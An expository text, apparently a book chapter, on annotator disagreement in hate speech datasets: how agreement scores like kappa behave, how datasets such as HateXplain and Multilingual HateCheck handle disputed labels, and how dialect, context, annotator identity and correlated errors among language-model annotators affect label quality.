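Researchers disagree about whether disputes like these have a right answer. Aroyo and Welty (2015) take the most radical position in *Truth Is a Lie*, arguing that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and that the nearest thing to it is what people agree on. Their alternative, crowd truth, collects many people's labels for the same sentence and uses the spread of answers to represent the range of reasonable interpretations.

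Plank (2022) makes a more moderate case in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. Annotation projects usually try to minimise variation, assuming this maximises data quality. Plank objects that labels can also differ because a judgement is subjective or several answers are plausible, and that removing this variation discards real information.

*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* reaches a similar view from experience. Its author, Wajdi Zaghouani, first worked on syntax, where a disagreement usually meant unclear guidelines or a mistake, and better guidelines fixed it. The same approach worked badly for hate speech, because Arabic speakers from different countries and with different politics often sincerely disagreed about which statements were offensive and why. Zaghouani's team wanted to study these disagreements. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from seven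 major conferences between 2020 and 2025, call the pursuit of a single answer a "consensus trap".

The case for a single label is mainly practical. A platform has to remove a post or leave it up, and a court has to convict or acquit. Röttger and colleagues point out that social media companies need models that apply their own policies, which can be very detailed. Facebook's moderator guidelines, leaked in 2021, ran to 300 pages. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) likewise recommends prescriptive guidelines for a moderation system. A single label is also fairer, since two users who post the same sentence should get the same treatment whoever reviews it. Under this approach, a disagreement is a problem to fix, because either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate.

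The two sides disagree partly because studying public opinion requires the spread of answers, while enforcing a policy requires a decision. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach inherently better, and ask only that researchers choose one and state their choice. But that choice does not settle the whole dispute.

Aroyo and Welty's strongest claim, that truth is simply consensus, is hard to accept as it stands, because a whole group of annotators can make the same mistake. Some differences between annotators are also errors rather than reasonable interpretations, since people misread texts and press the wrong button. Descriptive annotation has no rule to check a surprising label against, so it is hard to tell an unusual opinion from a mistake.

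Zhang and Çöltekin offer a partial solution for ratings on a scale. Their opposition index is twice the smaller of the shares at the low and high ends, multiplied by (1 − the share in the middle). If three people rate a comment "not offensive" and three rate it "offensive", the index is 1. If two choose each end and two choose "maybe", it is 0.44. A high value suggests two opposing camps rather than general hesitation. The index can't show whether a lone dissenter was careless.

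The best evidence for the other side is the experiment with 200 tweets, in which detailed guidelines cut the share of disagreeing pairs from 26% to 6%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from leaving people to decide for themselves what counts as hateful. But the guidelines asked annotators to set their opinions aside, and there is no reason to think those opinions changed. The people who would have disagreed under the descriptive prompt probably still do.

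Better guidelines can't settle everything, as the deportation tweet shows. Korre and colleagues could have told their annotators to consider the political context, or to ignore it. Either instruction would probably have increased agreement among the three, but the two instructions might have produced different labels. The disagreement would then have been between people who write guidelines, which kappa doesn't measure. In law, judges have the authority to make such a choice and parties can appeal against it, but when a dataset's creators make it, there is usually no one to appeal to.

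## What happens to disputed cases

Even with careful guidelines, annotators will give some texts different labels, or agree with each other but not with the dataset's creators. If the dataset has one gold label per text, its creators have to deal with these disputed cases before they publish. They can remove or rewrite the texts, ask the annotators to discuss them, take a majority vote, or let an expert decide. Some of these methods raise kappa without making annotators any better at recognising hate speech.

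Suppose three annotators label 100 texts as hateful or non-hateful and use the two labels equally often. All three agree on 70 texts and split two to one on the other 30. A split text has one agreeing pair out of three, so observed agreement is 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.5, which makes Fleiss' kappa (0.80 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.60.

If the researchers delete the 30 split texts, the annotators agree on all the remaining texts and kappa rises to 1.0. Deleting only half of the split texts would raise it to 0.76. The annotators haven't changed their minds in either case, and the same three people would probably score about 0.60 again on a new batch of similar texts.

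The table shows what each treatment would do to these 100 texts.

| Treatment | What comes out | Kappa if calculated afterwards | Gold label of the 30 split texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 70 texts | 1.0 | none, because the texts are gone |
| Rewriting | 100 texts, 30 of them new | up to 1.0, depending on the new labels | the new texts get labels of their own |
| Discussion | 100 texts | 1.0 | whatever the annotators settle on |
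| Majority vote | 100 texts | 0.60 | the label that two of the three chose |
| Expert override | 100 texts | 0.60 | the expert's label |

### Removal in SGHateCheck

*SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) adapts HateCheck for Singapore, with test cases in Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), Malay, Mandarin and Tamil. Each case inherited its gold label from its template, usually a translated or adapted HateCheck sentence. Sixteen annotators then marked 10,926 cases as hateful, non-hateful or nonsensical. The researchers dropped the 532 cases where the annotators reached no majority or the majority contradicted the gold label, leaving 10,394.

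| Language | Annotators per case | Cases on which annotators disagreed | Cases removed | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish | 3 | 279 (9.4%) | 41 (1.4%) | 0.800 |
| Malay | 3 | 212 (9.4%) | 45 (2.0%) | 0.817 |
| Mandarin | 3 | 518 (18.2%) | 71 (2.5%) | 0.682 |
| Tamil | 2 | 292 (10.2%) | 375 (13.2%) | 0.672 |

The Mandarin annotators disagreed most often, but the Tamil suite lost by far the largest share of its cases, mainly because only two people labelled each one and any disagreement left it without a majority. A third annotator would have broken most of those ties, and many of the 292 cases would probably have stayed in. The share of cases a dataset loses therefore depends on the number of annotators as well as on how contentious the texts are.

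The Tamil alpha of 0.672 must include the disputed cases, although Ng and colleagues describe alpha as the agreement on the cases that remained after removal. Both annotators gave the same label to every Tamil case that was kept, so alpha for those cases alone would be 1.0. Including disputed cases is the better practice, because the score then reflects the annotators' work before any cases were removed.

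In 83 of the removed Tamil cases, the two annotators agreed with each other but not with the gold label. Alpha counts these as full agreement, although their gold labels are the most in doubt. Translation may have changed the meaning of some cases and made their gold labels wrong. If so, removing them was a useful safeguard.

Removing disputed cases never changes a gold label, and it leaves a set of texts whose labels most annotators confirmed, which suits a test suite. It can also upset the balance between groups, so Röttger and colleagues removed 173 cases from HateCheck although only 22 had failed their check. They calculated the kappa of 0.93 for all 3,901 cases, including the ones they removed. Ng and colleagues removed only the disputed cases, so some groups may have lost more cases than others.

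### Rewriting in Hatemoji

Emoji can make a harmless sentence hateful. For example, a statement that a new manager is a woman becomes hateful if the writer adds an emoji that expresses disgust. For *HATEMOJI*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) wrote 3,930 short statements to test whether software detects this kind of hate. Three trained annotators with experience of hate speech projects labelled every statement and could also flag it as unrealistic.

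The researchers reviewed all 289 cases that annotators had flagged or disagreed on. They interviewed the annotators one at a time to find out whether the problem was the text or an annotator's mistake. They judged 119 cases to be ambiguous or unrealistic, wrote replacements and sent these back for labelling, and nobody raised further problems. They presumably attributed the other 170 cases to annotator error.

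Rewriting disputed cases keeps a test suite at full size, and the researchers still decide every gold label. But if annotators couldn't agree whether an emoji was mocking or friendly, replacing the text with a clearer one leaves that question unanswered. Software that passes the finished suite may still struggle with the uses of emoji that people found hardest to read.

Randolph's kappa for the final set was 0.85. The researchers had already used the annotators' objections to improve the texts, so this score probably overstates how clear the original statements were.

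The 0.85 is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. Even if all 289 reviewed cases had been two-to-one splits and none had been replaced, observed agreement would have been 0.95 and Randolph's kappa 0.90. If the 119 replacements drew no disagreement, kappa should have been at least 0.94. The calculation must have included something else, which can't be identified from the published counts.

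### Consensus by discussion in HateCheckHIn

*HateCheckHIn* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2022) extended HateCheck to Hindi and to sentences that mix Hindi and English, with 5,884 test cases in all. Two doctoral students who had worked on hate speech before labelled every case, then discussed each disagreement until they agreed on a final label. The researchers also removed 43 unrealistic cases. They report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.95.

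They don't state whether this score came before or after the discussion, but it almost certainly came before, because two people who have resolved every disagreement have identical labels and a kappa of exactly 1. About 76% of the cases are hateful, so a kappa of 0.95 means the students disagreed on roughly 110 cases, which were probably the ones they discussed.

The discussion's effect on the gold labels is less clear. Das and colleagues had written each case to fit one label, which the annotators then checked. But Das and colleagues call the result of the discussion the "final agreed label", which suggests that two students who agreed with each other could overturn the original label.

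### Why the score has to come before the discussion

If annotators discuss disputed cases until they agree on every label, a kappa calculated afterward is always 1, however unclear the guidelines or hard the texts, so it provides no information about the labels. Kappa's correction for chance also makes no sense if one annotator's label depends on what another has just said.

Krippendorff made this a formal requirement. As Artstein and Poesio report, he argued that labels can show whether others could reproduce a result only if they meet three conditions:

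- The annotators follow complete, clear instructions that the researchers fixed in advance.
- The researchers state how they chose the annotators, so that others could recruit similar people.
- The annotators work independently of each other.

Artstein and Poesio list common practices that break the last condition, such as asking annotators to discuss their judgements and then vote, or to consult each other when the instructions don't cover a problem. They write that labels produced either way can't be used to measure reproducibility. They doubt that all of Krippendorff's advice suits language research, but they still require annotators to work independently.

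Annotators can still discuss disputed cases if researchers first save their separate labels and calculate the score from them. The Myanmar project followed this order every day, but what the annotators learned in one day's call with their trainer influenced their labels the next day. By the fourth round, the scores measured agreement among people who had talked to each other for three days, not agreement between strangers who had only the written guidelines.

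Discussing disputed cases helps annotators find mistakes and gaps in the guidelines. An annotator who misread a negation will usually admit it once a colleague points it out. If two annotators follow the guidelines carefully and still reach opposite answers, the guidelines allow both. Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025), in *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, repeatedly revised their guidelines for this reason while annotators were labelling Turkish tweets. They added examples and explained what to do when a tweet attacks several groups or expresses hatred indirectly. After a change like this, earlier scores only measure agreement under the old guidelines, so researchers need to measure it again on new texts.

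When annotators settle a disputed label by discussion, the main risk is that one gives way because the other is more senior, confident or stubborn. The final label will look the same as if the argument had persuaded them. The risk seems greatest with only two annotators, because neither can point to a third person who agrees. An easy test would be to ask annotators privately, a week later, which label they now think is right.

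Discussion can also hide a minority view. Suppose four annotators consider a comment harmless, and a fifth, who belongs to the group it mentions, considers it hateful. A majority vote would make the gold label "non-hateful", but the individual labels would still show the four-to-one split. If the fifth annotator gives in during discussion, the final labels are unanimous. Keeping the original labels preserves the split. Dehghan and colleagues add that discussion takes a lot of time and may not produce agreement.

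### Majority vote in HateXplain

Three crowd workers labelled each of the 20,148 posts in HateXplain as hate speech, offensive or normal. The dataset's gold labels come from majority votes. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined the individual labels and found that the workers had disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts.

The majority vote removes dissent from HateXplain's gold labels, but it doesn't change the agreement score of 0.46, which researchers calculate from the individual labels. If all the disputed training posts were two-to-one splits, the vote overruled about 7,500 individual labels, or one in six. Ng and colleagues, who used HateXplain to train models, also mention an "undecided" class, presumably for posts on which all three workers chose different labels.

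In the test set, workers disagreed on 67.9% of the posts whose majority label was "offensive", 50.5% of those labelled "hate speech" and 35.5% of those labelled "normal". Of the 950 disputed test posts, 405 (42.6%) were split between "hate speech" and "offensive". It would have been about a third if the three possible pairs of labels had been equally common.

Disputes do concentrate on the line between hateful and offensive, as Muhumuza and colleagues conclude, but only moderately. In the other 57.4% of disputed posts, at least one worker saw nothing wrong, so the workers disagreed about whether the post was abusive. That is arguably a bigger disagreement than one about how severe the abuse was.

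The line between hateful and offensive matters more once someone simplifies the dataset. Ng and colleagues needed two labels, so they counted HateXplain's hate speech posts as hateful and everything else as non-hateful. A post with two votes for hate speech and one for offensive became hateful, while a post with those votes reversed became non-hateful. The two posts differ by one crowd worker's vote, and the labels give a model trained on them no information about how close the decision was.

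### Expert override in Multilingual HateCheck

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) contains versions of HateCheck in ten languages, with 36,582 cases. One native-speaking expert per language wrote the cases and set the gold labels. Three native speakers, recruited through a crowdwork company, then labelled each case following written guidelines.

In some languages they often contradicted the expert. The table gives the share of cases in which at least two of the three did.

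| Language | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 27 | 0.73% |
| Polish | 78 | 2.04% |
| Spanish | 90 | 2.40% |
| Portuguese | 152 | 4.12% |
| German | 153 | 4.20% |
| Hindi | 174 | 4.88% |
| Arabic | 252 | 7.05% |
| Dutch | 362 | 9.61% |
| Mandarin | 388 | 11.48% |
| French | 789 | 21.22% |

The disputed cases total 2,465, or 6.7% of the suite. The experts reviewed them and concluded that annotators had misapplied the guidelines in the great majority. Some had missed obvious slurs. Others had labelled general abuse, or attacks on people without protected status, as hate speech. The researchers therefore kept every case and every expert label.

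Expert override is reasonable when the gold label is meant to follow a rule. If the rule excludes professions and two annotators call an insult to politicians hateful, they are wrong under that rule even though they outnumber the expert. Override doesn't change kappa, because the annotators' own labels stay the same. A low kappa here would be evidence about the annotators and the guidelines, but the gold labels could still be correct.

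The experts were judging disputes about their own labels, which is a weakness. French annotators contradicted the expert 29 times as often as Italian annotators, although both groups were supposed to apply the same definition. This could be because the French annotators were careless or because the French sentences were less clear. Dehghan and colleagues are sceptical of expert override because they think hate speech is too subjective to assume that an expert with the full context can always find one unambiguous label.

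Removing the disputed cases would have cut the French suite of about 3,700 cases by at least a fifth. A majority vote would have reversed 789 gold labels, and a detector that matched the expert on every case would then have scored 79% instead of 100%. Röttger and colleagues published all the annotators' labels and marked the cases in which the majority differed from the expert, so anyone who distrusts the expert's override can undo it.

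### Slips, ambiguous texts and conflicts of value

How to handle disputed texts depends on why the annotators disagreed. In the example with 100 texts, kappa is 0.60 whether the 30 splits come from careless reading, unclear sentences or deep moral differences.

A slip is a label that the annotator would change after a second look, for example because they overlooked the word "not" or pressed the wrong key near the end of a long session.

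An ambiguous text has more than one reasonable reading. The reply "Exactly, well said" may be hateful if it answers a hateful post, but an annotator who sees only the reply has to guess. Dehghan and colleagues cite a 2023 study that makes this argument about replies, and another from the same year in which annotators labelled comments more consistently when they could see the context.

In a conflict of value, annotators understand the text in the same way but disagree about whether it is hateful. Dehghan and colleagues' guidelines put statements like "[GROUP] should not vote" in a category of hate speech called discriminatory discourse. Their annotators argued about this category more than almost any other, and tweets in it often also received the label "no hate speech". They understood what these tweets meant but disagreed about whether a demand to deny people a right is hatred or a political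 opinion.

| Kind of dispute | How to recognise it | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | the annotator changes the label when shown the text again | correct the label, or take a majority vote |
| Ambiguous text | annotators can explain both readings, and would agree if they knew which one the writer meant | add context, rewrite the text, or leave it out of a test suite |
| Conflict of value | annotators understand each other's reasons and keep their own labels | keep all the labels, or apply a stated rule and publish the dissent |

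Majority voting handles careless mistakes very well. If three annotators each make independent mistakes on 1.5% of texts, the majority will be wrong on only about one text in 1,500. Majority voting does much worse with conflicts of value, where the winning label depends on who is in the group. Dehghan and colleagues repeat an example from a 2023 study in which seven people judge a remark that women should stay in the kitchen. Four men find it inoffensive, while two women and one man find it offensive, so the gold label is "inoffensive" even though both women disagree.

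Researchers usually need to ask the annotators to find out which kind of dispute they have. Kirk and colleagues interviewed annotators but sorted disputes into only two groups, faults in the dataset and errors by annotators. If an annotator understood both the sentence and the rule but still thought the label was wrong, the dispute would have counted as an annotator error. That is consistent with asking people to apply a rule, but it means nobody knows how many of the 170 supposed errors were objections.

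Muhumuza and colleagues tested whether disputes came from misreading. HateXplain's workers had also highlighted the words that justified their choice of label, so if misreading caused the disputes, workers who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. For disputes between hate speech and offensive, they measured overlap as the number of words both workers highlighted, divided by the number that at least one of them highlighted. The average was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one, which is not a significant difference. Some pairs who disagreed had highlighted exactly the same words.

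This makes misreading an unlikely explanation for most of these disputes. But a worker who highlights the right words can still click the wrong label or may have misunderstood where the guidelines drew the line, so a dispute doesn't show that the workers held different values. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three labels per post are too few to separate real differences in standards from noise.

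### A comparison on Turkish tweets

Dehghan and colleagues compared several ways of handling disagreement on 11,021 Turkish tweets about subjects such as refugees, Greece, ethnic minorities and LGBTQ+ people. Three annotators put each tweet into one or more of six categories, ranging from no hate speech to threats. The researchers then trained a Turkish version of the language model BERT on different selections of tweets. One contained only tweets for which all three annotators had chosen the same single category. Another added tweets with a clear majority. The last used every tweet and applied a fixed rule to ties, such as taking the mildest or the most severe of the tied categories.

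They tested each model on two sets of tweets, one where all annotators agreed on every tweet and one that also included tweets where a clear majority agreed. The table shows the results for classifying tweets as hate speech or not. The scores are macro-F1 out of 100, which gives equal weight to performance on both labels.

| Training tweets | Test on full agreement only | Test that adds clear majorities |
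|---|---|---|
| Full agreement only | 88.0 | 73.2 |
| Plus clear majorities | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| All tweets, mildest category in a tie | 90.6 | 82.2 |
| All tweets, most severe category in a tie | 83.5 | 83.6 |

In the first row, a model trained and tested only on tweets with full agreement scores 88.0, but the same model scores 73.2 when the test includes tweets on which one annotator dissented. Researchers who discarded every disputed tweet would report only the higher score. Removing disputed tweets also raises the share of harmless ones, because annotators agreed most easily that a tweet was harmless.

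On the wider test, every method that kept the disputed tweets in the training data scored between 81.4 and 84.1. Even choosing a label at random in a tie gave 81.4. For this dataset, keeping disputed tweets mattered much more than how the researchers labelled those without a majority.

Another of their experiments gives less reason to worry about removing disputed tweets from training data. Annotators had also rated how hateful each tweet was from 0 to 10, and this experiment counted a tweet as undisputed if its three ratings were all zero or all above zero, which is a looser standard than choosing the same category. A model trained only on undisputed tweets scored 77.9 on the full test set, and a model trained on everything scored 78.4. However, the first model scored 89.6 on undisputed test tweets, so removing disputed cases from the test still made it look almost 12 points better.

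Muhumuza and colleagues found a similar gap in English. Their BERT model, trained on HateXplain's majority labels, was right on 80% of unanimous test posts and 58% of disputed ones. Training on vote proportions instead, so that a two-to-one split counted as two-thirds one label and one-third the other, made no significant difference. A model that learned each worker's habits separately did slightly worse on disputed posts, at 55%.

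Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Muhumuza and colleagues marked a prediction as correct only if it matched the majority, so a model that sided with the outvoted worker got no credit. This happened in about 30% of the predictions on disputed posts. Dehghan and colleagues' wider test has the same limitation, and it also leaves out the tweets with no clear majority, which were among the most disputed in the collection.

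## How annotators can agree and be wrong

Researchers usually review a text because annotators disagree about it, so a wrong label that every annotator chooses usually enters the dataset without review. Shared errors like this, in which most annotators make the same mistake for the same reason, don't lower Fleiss' kappa. The more common they are, the weaker a high kappa is as evidence that the labels are correct by the standard the dataset claims to follow, such as a written rule.

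### Two datasets with a kappa of 0.92

Suppose five annotators label a large collection of texts, half of which are hateful. Each annotator mislabels 2% of the texts, independently of the others. Observed agreement is then 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.961 and chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is 0.92.

The majority label is wrong only if at least three of the five annotators make a mistake on the same text. The probability is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵, or about one in 13,000.

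Now suppose that 10% of the texts mislead everyone, perhaps because they contain slang that none of the annotators knows. On these texts, each annotator chooses the wrong label 98% of the time and the right one only by accident. Two annotators still agree on 96.1% of them, because agreement depends only on whether their labels match. If half the misleading texts are hateful, the labels stay balanced and kappa is 0.92 again. But the majority label is now wrong on 10% of texts. In a collection of 10,000, the number of wrong gold labels rises from about one to about 1,000.

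Kappa still rounds to 0.92 if all the misleading texts are harmless ones that annotators mistake for hate speech. In that case, about 60% of the labels are "hateful" and chance agreement is 0.518.

Most real datasets probably lie somewhere between complete independence and texts that fool everybody. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the probability that two judges are both wrong. They apply it to language models, but it holds for people too. If both annotators have the error rate e, and the correlation between their errors is r (0 for independent errors, 1 if they always err together), then:

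both wrong = e² + r × e(1 − e)

If the labels are balanced and annotators err equally often on hateful and non-hateful texts, Fleiss' kappa depends on the same two quantities:

kappa = 1 − 4e(1 − e)(1 − r)

Many combinations of e and r produce the same kappa. The third row of the table is the collection with 10% misleading texts.

| Each annotator's error rate | Correlation between errors | Kappa | Texts that both annotators get wrong |
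|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.92 | 0.04% |
| 5% | 0.59 | 0.92 | 3% |
| 11.6% | 0.81 | 0.92 | 9.6% |
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 23% |

A reader who knows only the kappa can't tell which row describes the dataset.

### What five matching labels are worth

How strongly agreement supports the label on a single text depends on how accurately annotators label texts of that kind. Suppose a text is as likely to be hateful as not, and each of five annotators independently labels it correctly with probability a. The odds that the majority label is right are then (a / (1 − a))^k, where k is the number of annotators in the majority minus the number in the minority. So k is 5 when all five agree, 3 for a four-to-one split and 1 for a three-to-two split.

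| Annotators' accuracy on this kind of text | Majority right, 3 to 2 | Majority right, 4 to 1 | Majority right, 5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 93% | 99% |
| 60% | 60% | 77% | 88% |
| 40% | 40% | 23% | 12% |

If annotators are right 70% of the time, a single annotator's judgement is mediocre but a unanimous label is reliable. In the last row, most people misread the text, so a unanimous label is less likely to be correct than a split one. The labels don't show which row a text belongs to.

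Shared errors also limit how reliable a unanimous label can be. If five annotators are each 98% accurate and their errors are independent, the odds in favour of a unanimous label are about 280 million to one. If one text in 1,000 misleads everybody, the odds can't exceed 999 to one, however many annotators take part, because adding annotators only reduces the effect of independent errors.

### Dialect

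African American English is a dialect common among African Americans, though not all of them use it and not all its speakers are African American. Some of its phrases sound ruder to outsiders than to the people who use them. "I saw his ass yesterday", for example, means "I saw him yesterday".

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used a statistical model to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. That probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in Davidson and colleagues' dataset and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in Founta and colleagues' dataset. These correlations could reflect how the two teams collected their tweets as well as how annotators read them, so the researchers ran an experiment.

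They took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and collected five labels per tweet from each of three groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the writer's likely race. All three groups answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

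| What workers knew | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to me |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the writer | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All three groups saw the same tweets, so information about the writer was enough to cut "yes" answers to the first question by between a fifth and a third. On the second question, only the drop among workers who considered the writer's race was statistically significant.

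Annotators who lack the same information will tend to err in the same direction, and a majority vote can't correct that. Classifiers trained on their labels can then repeat the errors. In 2019, a classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on the Davidson tweets marked 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of White Americans.

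The experiment doesn't prove that the better-informed answers were right. Three-quarters of the workers were White, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But if the labels are supposed to capture what the writer meant, annotators who know the dialect are better able to judge.

### Who the annotators are

In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016), feminist and anti-racism activists labelled 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither. Crowd workers without special knowledge then labelled the same tweets. The paper calls the activists experts and the crowd workers amateurs.

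The amateurs' kappa with one another was 0.57, but their majority label had a kappa of only 0.34 with the experts' labels. If the amateurs' mistakes were independent, the second figure should have been higher than the first. When two annotators err independently and use the labels in similar proportions, the kappa between them is roughly the square of the kappa between either one and the correct labels. In the collection with 2% errors, for example, each annotator has a kappa of 0.96 with the correct labels, so the kappa between two annotators is about 0.96², or 0.92. By this rule, an individual amateur should have had a kappa of about 0.75 with the correct labels, and the majority label should have done better still. The rule is only approximate for four labels, but 0.34 is far below 0.75.

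The most likely reason is that the amateurs shared a looser standard. Their majority label marked 26% of the tweets as racist, sexist or both, while the experts marked 15%. The experts may also have been inconsistent. Waseem treated them as a single annotator to protect their privacy and reported no agreement score for them.

*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James et al., 2023) examined which annotators departed from expert labels. The 140 tweets in the study mentioned public figures, such as journalists and activists, who were likely targets of misogynistic abuse and had agreed to the research. Two researchers labelled the tweets, and a third, a specialist in anti-discrimination law, settled the final labels, with 50 tweets hateful and 90 not. In the first phase, 109 American crowd workers each labelled 15 tweets as hate speech or not. In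 the second, they each labelled 15 others using five categories of hate speech and one for everything else, which brought the total to 3,270 labels.

In the first phase, workers on the political left matched the expert labels on 70.3% of tweets, compared with 62.6% for workers on the right and 57.5% for those in the centre. These figures are modest, because always answering "not hate speech" would have matched the experts about 64% of the time. Workers on the right labelled 41.5% of tweets hateful, compared with 28.9% for workers on the left. Men and women matched the experts about equally often. Workers who scored higher on a questionnaire about benevolent sexism, a patronising and protective attitude towards women, tended to match the experts less often and to flag more tweets.

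Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15 in the first phase and 0.16 in the second, so these workers weren't agreeing on a mistake. But the study links labels to attitudes that recruitment might select for, and a team made up mostly of people with one outlook would bring the same tendency to every text. The researchers did not report agreement within each political group, so it is still unclear whether like-minded workers agree with one another more. They also accept that expert labels aren't the truth about a concept as contested as hate speech.

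### Comments without their conversation

Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation*, tested how hiding the discussion around a comment affects annotation. They collected 10,759 English comments and replies from 100 discussions under YouTube videos about COVID-19. Ten master's students in Ljubljana, all experienced in hate speech annotation, labelled them "acceptable", "inappropriate", "offensive" or "violent".

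In the first round, the students read whole discussions in order. Two weeks later the group labelled the same comments one at a time, in random order and without the discussion. Two students labelled each comment in each round, and no student saw the same comment twice.

Alpha was 0.035 higher on average when the students could see the discussion, and eight of the ten agreed more with their colleagues then. The effect was clearer for replies than for comments that started a thread, which makes sense because a reply depends more on what came before.

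The comment "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb" appeared under a video of the US president meeting members of Congress. Both students who saw it there labelled it violent, and both students who saw it on its own labelled it acceptable. Agreement was perfect in both rounds, even though the labels were opposite.

Without the discussion, the students' labels shifted mostly in one direction, and the share of "acceptable" labels rose by 2.5 percentage points. Comparing labels for the same comment between rounds, Ljubešić and colleagues counted 62 that went from "violent" with the discussion to "acceptable" without it, and 23 that went the other way. Only 52 were "violent" both times. Different students labelled a comment in each round, so some labels were bound to change, but that doesn't explain why the changes were so lopsided. A researcher who had only the second round would have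 had a slightly lower alpha and missed much of the most serious content.

### Reclaimed slurs

The meaning of a reclaimed slur depends on who is speaking and to whom, and a post often shows neither. Researchers sometimes recruit annotators from the group the slur targets, assuming they will know what the writer meant. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested whether such annotators agree with one another.

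The study used 100 posts for each of three slurs, used against Black people, gay people and women. Twenty-one untrained annotators from these communities, recruited through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, completed the task. They judged, among other things, whether the slur was derogatory and whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, first supposing that the writer belonged to the group and then that the writer did not.

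Overall, alpha was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. The highest alpha on any question was 0.33, for whether the slur against women was derogatory. On whether to report a post by a member of the targeted group, alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three slurs. In interviews, seven of the annotators described very different personal histories with the slurs.

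These low scores come from a small group of people with no rule to follow, and Chance and colleagues do not claim that the group represents its communities. Still, the scores are a useful contrast with what outsiders might produce. Five outsiders who believe that the slur is always hateful would label every such post the same way, and their perfect agreement would hide the disagreement among members of the community.

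Some posts also required particular knowledge to label correctly. In British slang, a slur against gay people is also a word for cigarettes, and several annotators noticed posts that used it that way. A team that didn't know this meaning could unanimously label a post about smoking as hate speech.

### Language models as annotators

Some projects now use language models as annotators. A researcher can run one model several times, or several models once each, and calculate kappa from their labels. Whether that kappa means much depends on whether the errors are independent across runs.

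Repeated runs of one model are like asking the same person again. Their agreement shows that the model's answer is stable, but it can still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 graduate-level science questions. When a model from each company chose the same wrong answer, each usually gave it with high consistency, averaging about 0.85 for the OpenAI model and 0.78 for the Anthropic one in one comparison. All four models in the study got six of the questions wrong. The samples are small, and one of the comparisons rested on only 12 questions that both models missed, too few for a statistically significant result.

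Larger studies also find that different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analyzed the results of 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. A Google model and a Writer model did so on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so choosing more accurate models won't necessarily make a better panel.

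*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can make a majority vote wrong. Fifteen models answered multiple-choice questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On questions that models got wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false statements, using both their internal activity and their answers to read their judgements. In one version of the internal test, errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. Both models in a pair accepted a false statement 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% of the time across them. In another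 version, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the average of n correlated ones. If every pair of annotators has the same correlation r between their errors, that number is n / (1 + (n − 1) × r). With a correlation of 0.25, nine annotators are equivalent to three independent ones, and no number of annotators is equivalent to more than four. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models acting as judges were equivalent to about two independent votes, which is the result the formula gives for a correlation of 0.44 between every pair.

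These studies used factual questions, and models may err differently on hate speech. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test with German TikTok comments about immigration. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 judged whether each comment was hostile to immigrants. GPT-5.2 answered either one overall question or two narrower ones, and Qwen3.5 answered with or without a reasoning step first. The researchers compared the results with labels from crowd workers.

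All four model versions flagged far more comments about border control than the crowd workers did, by 45 and 49 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 55 and 63 for Qwen3.5. Hakimi and colleagues attribute this to the models reacting to words about borders in negative comments, whatever position the writer was taking. Agreement between the two models on this topic would look like confirmation of a label that the crowd workers usually rejected. The topic had too few comments to affect the overall results much.

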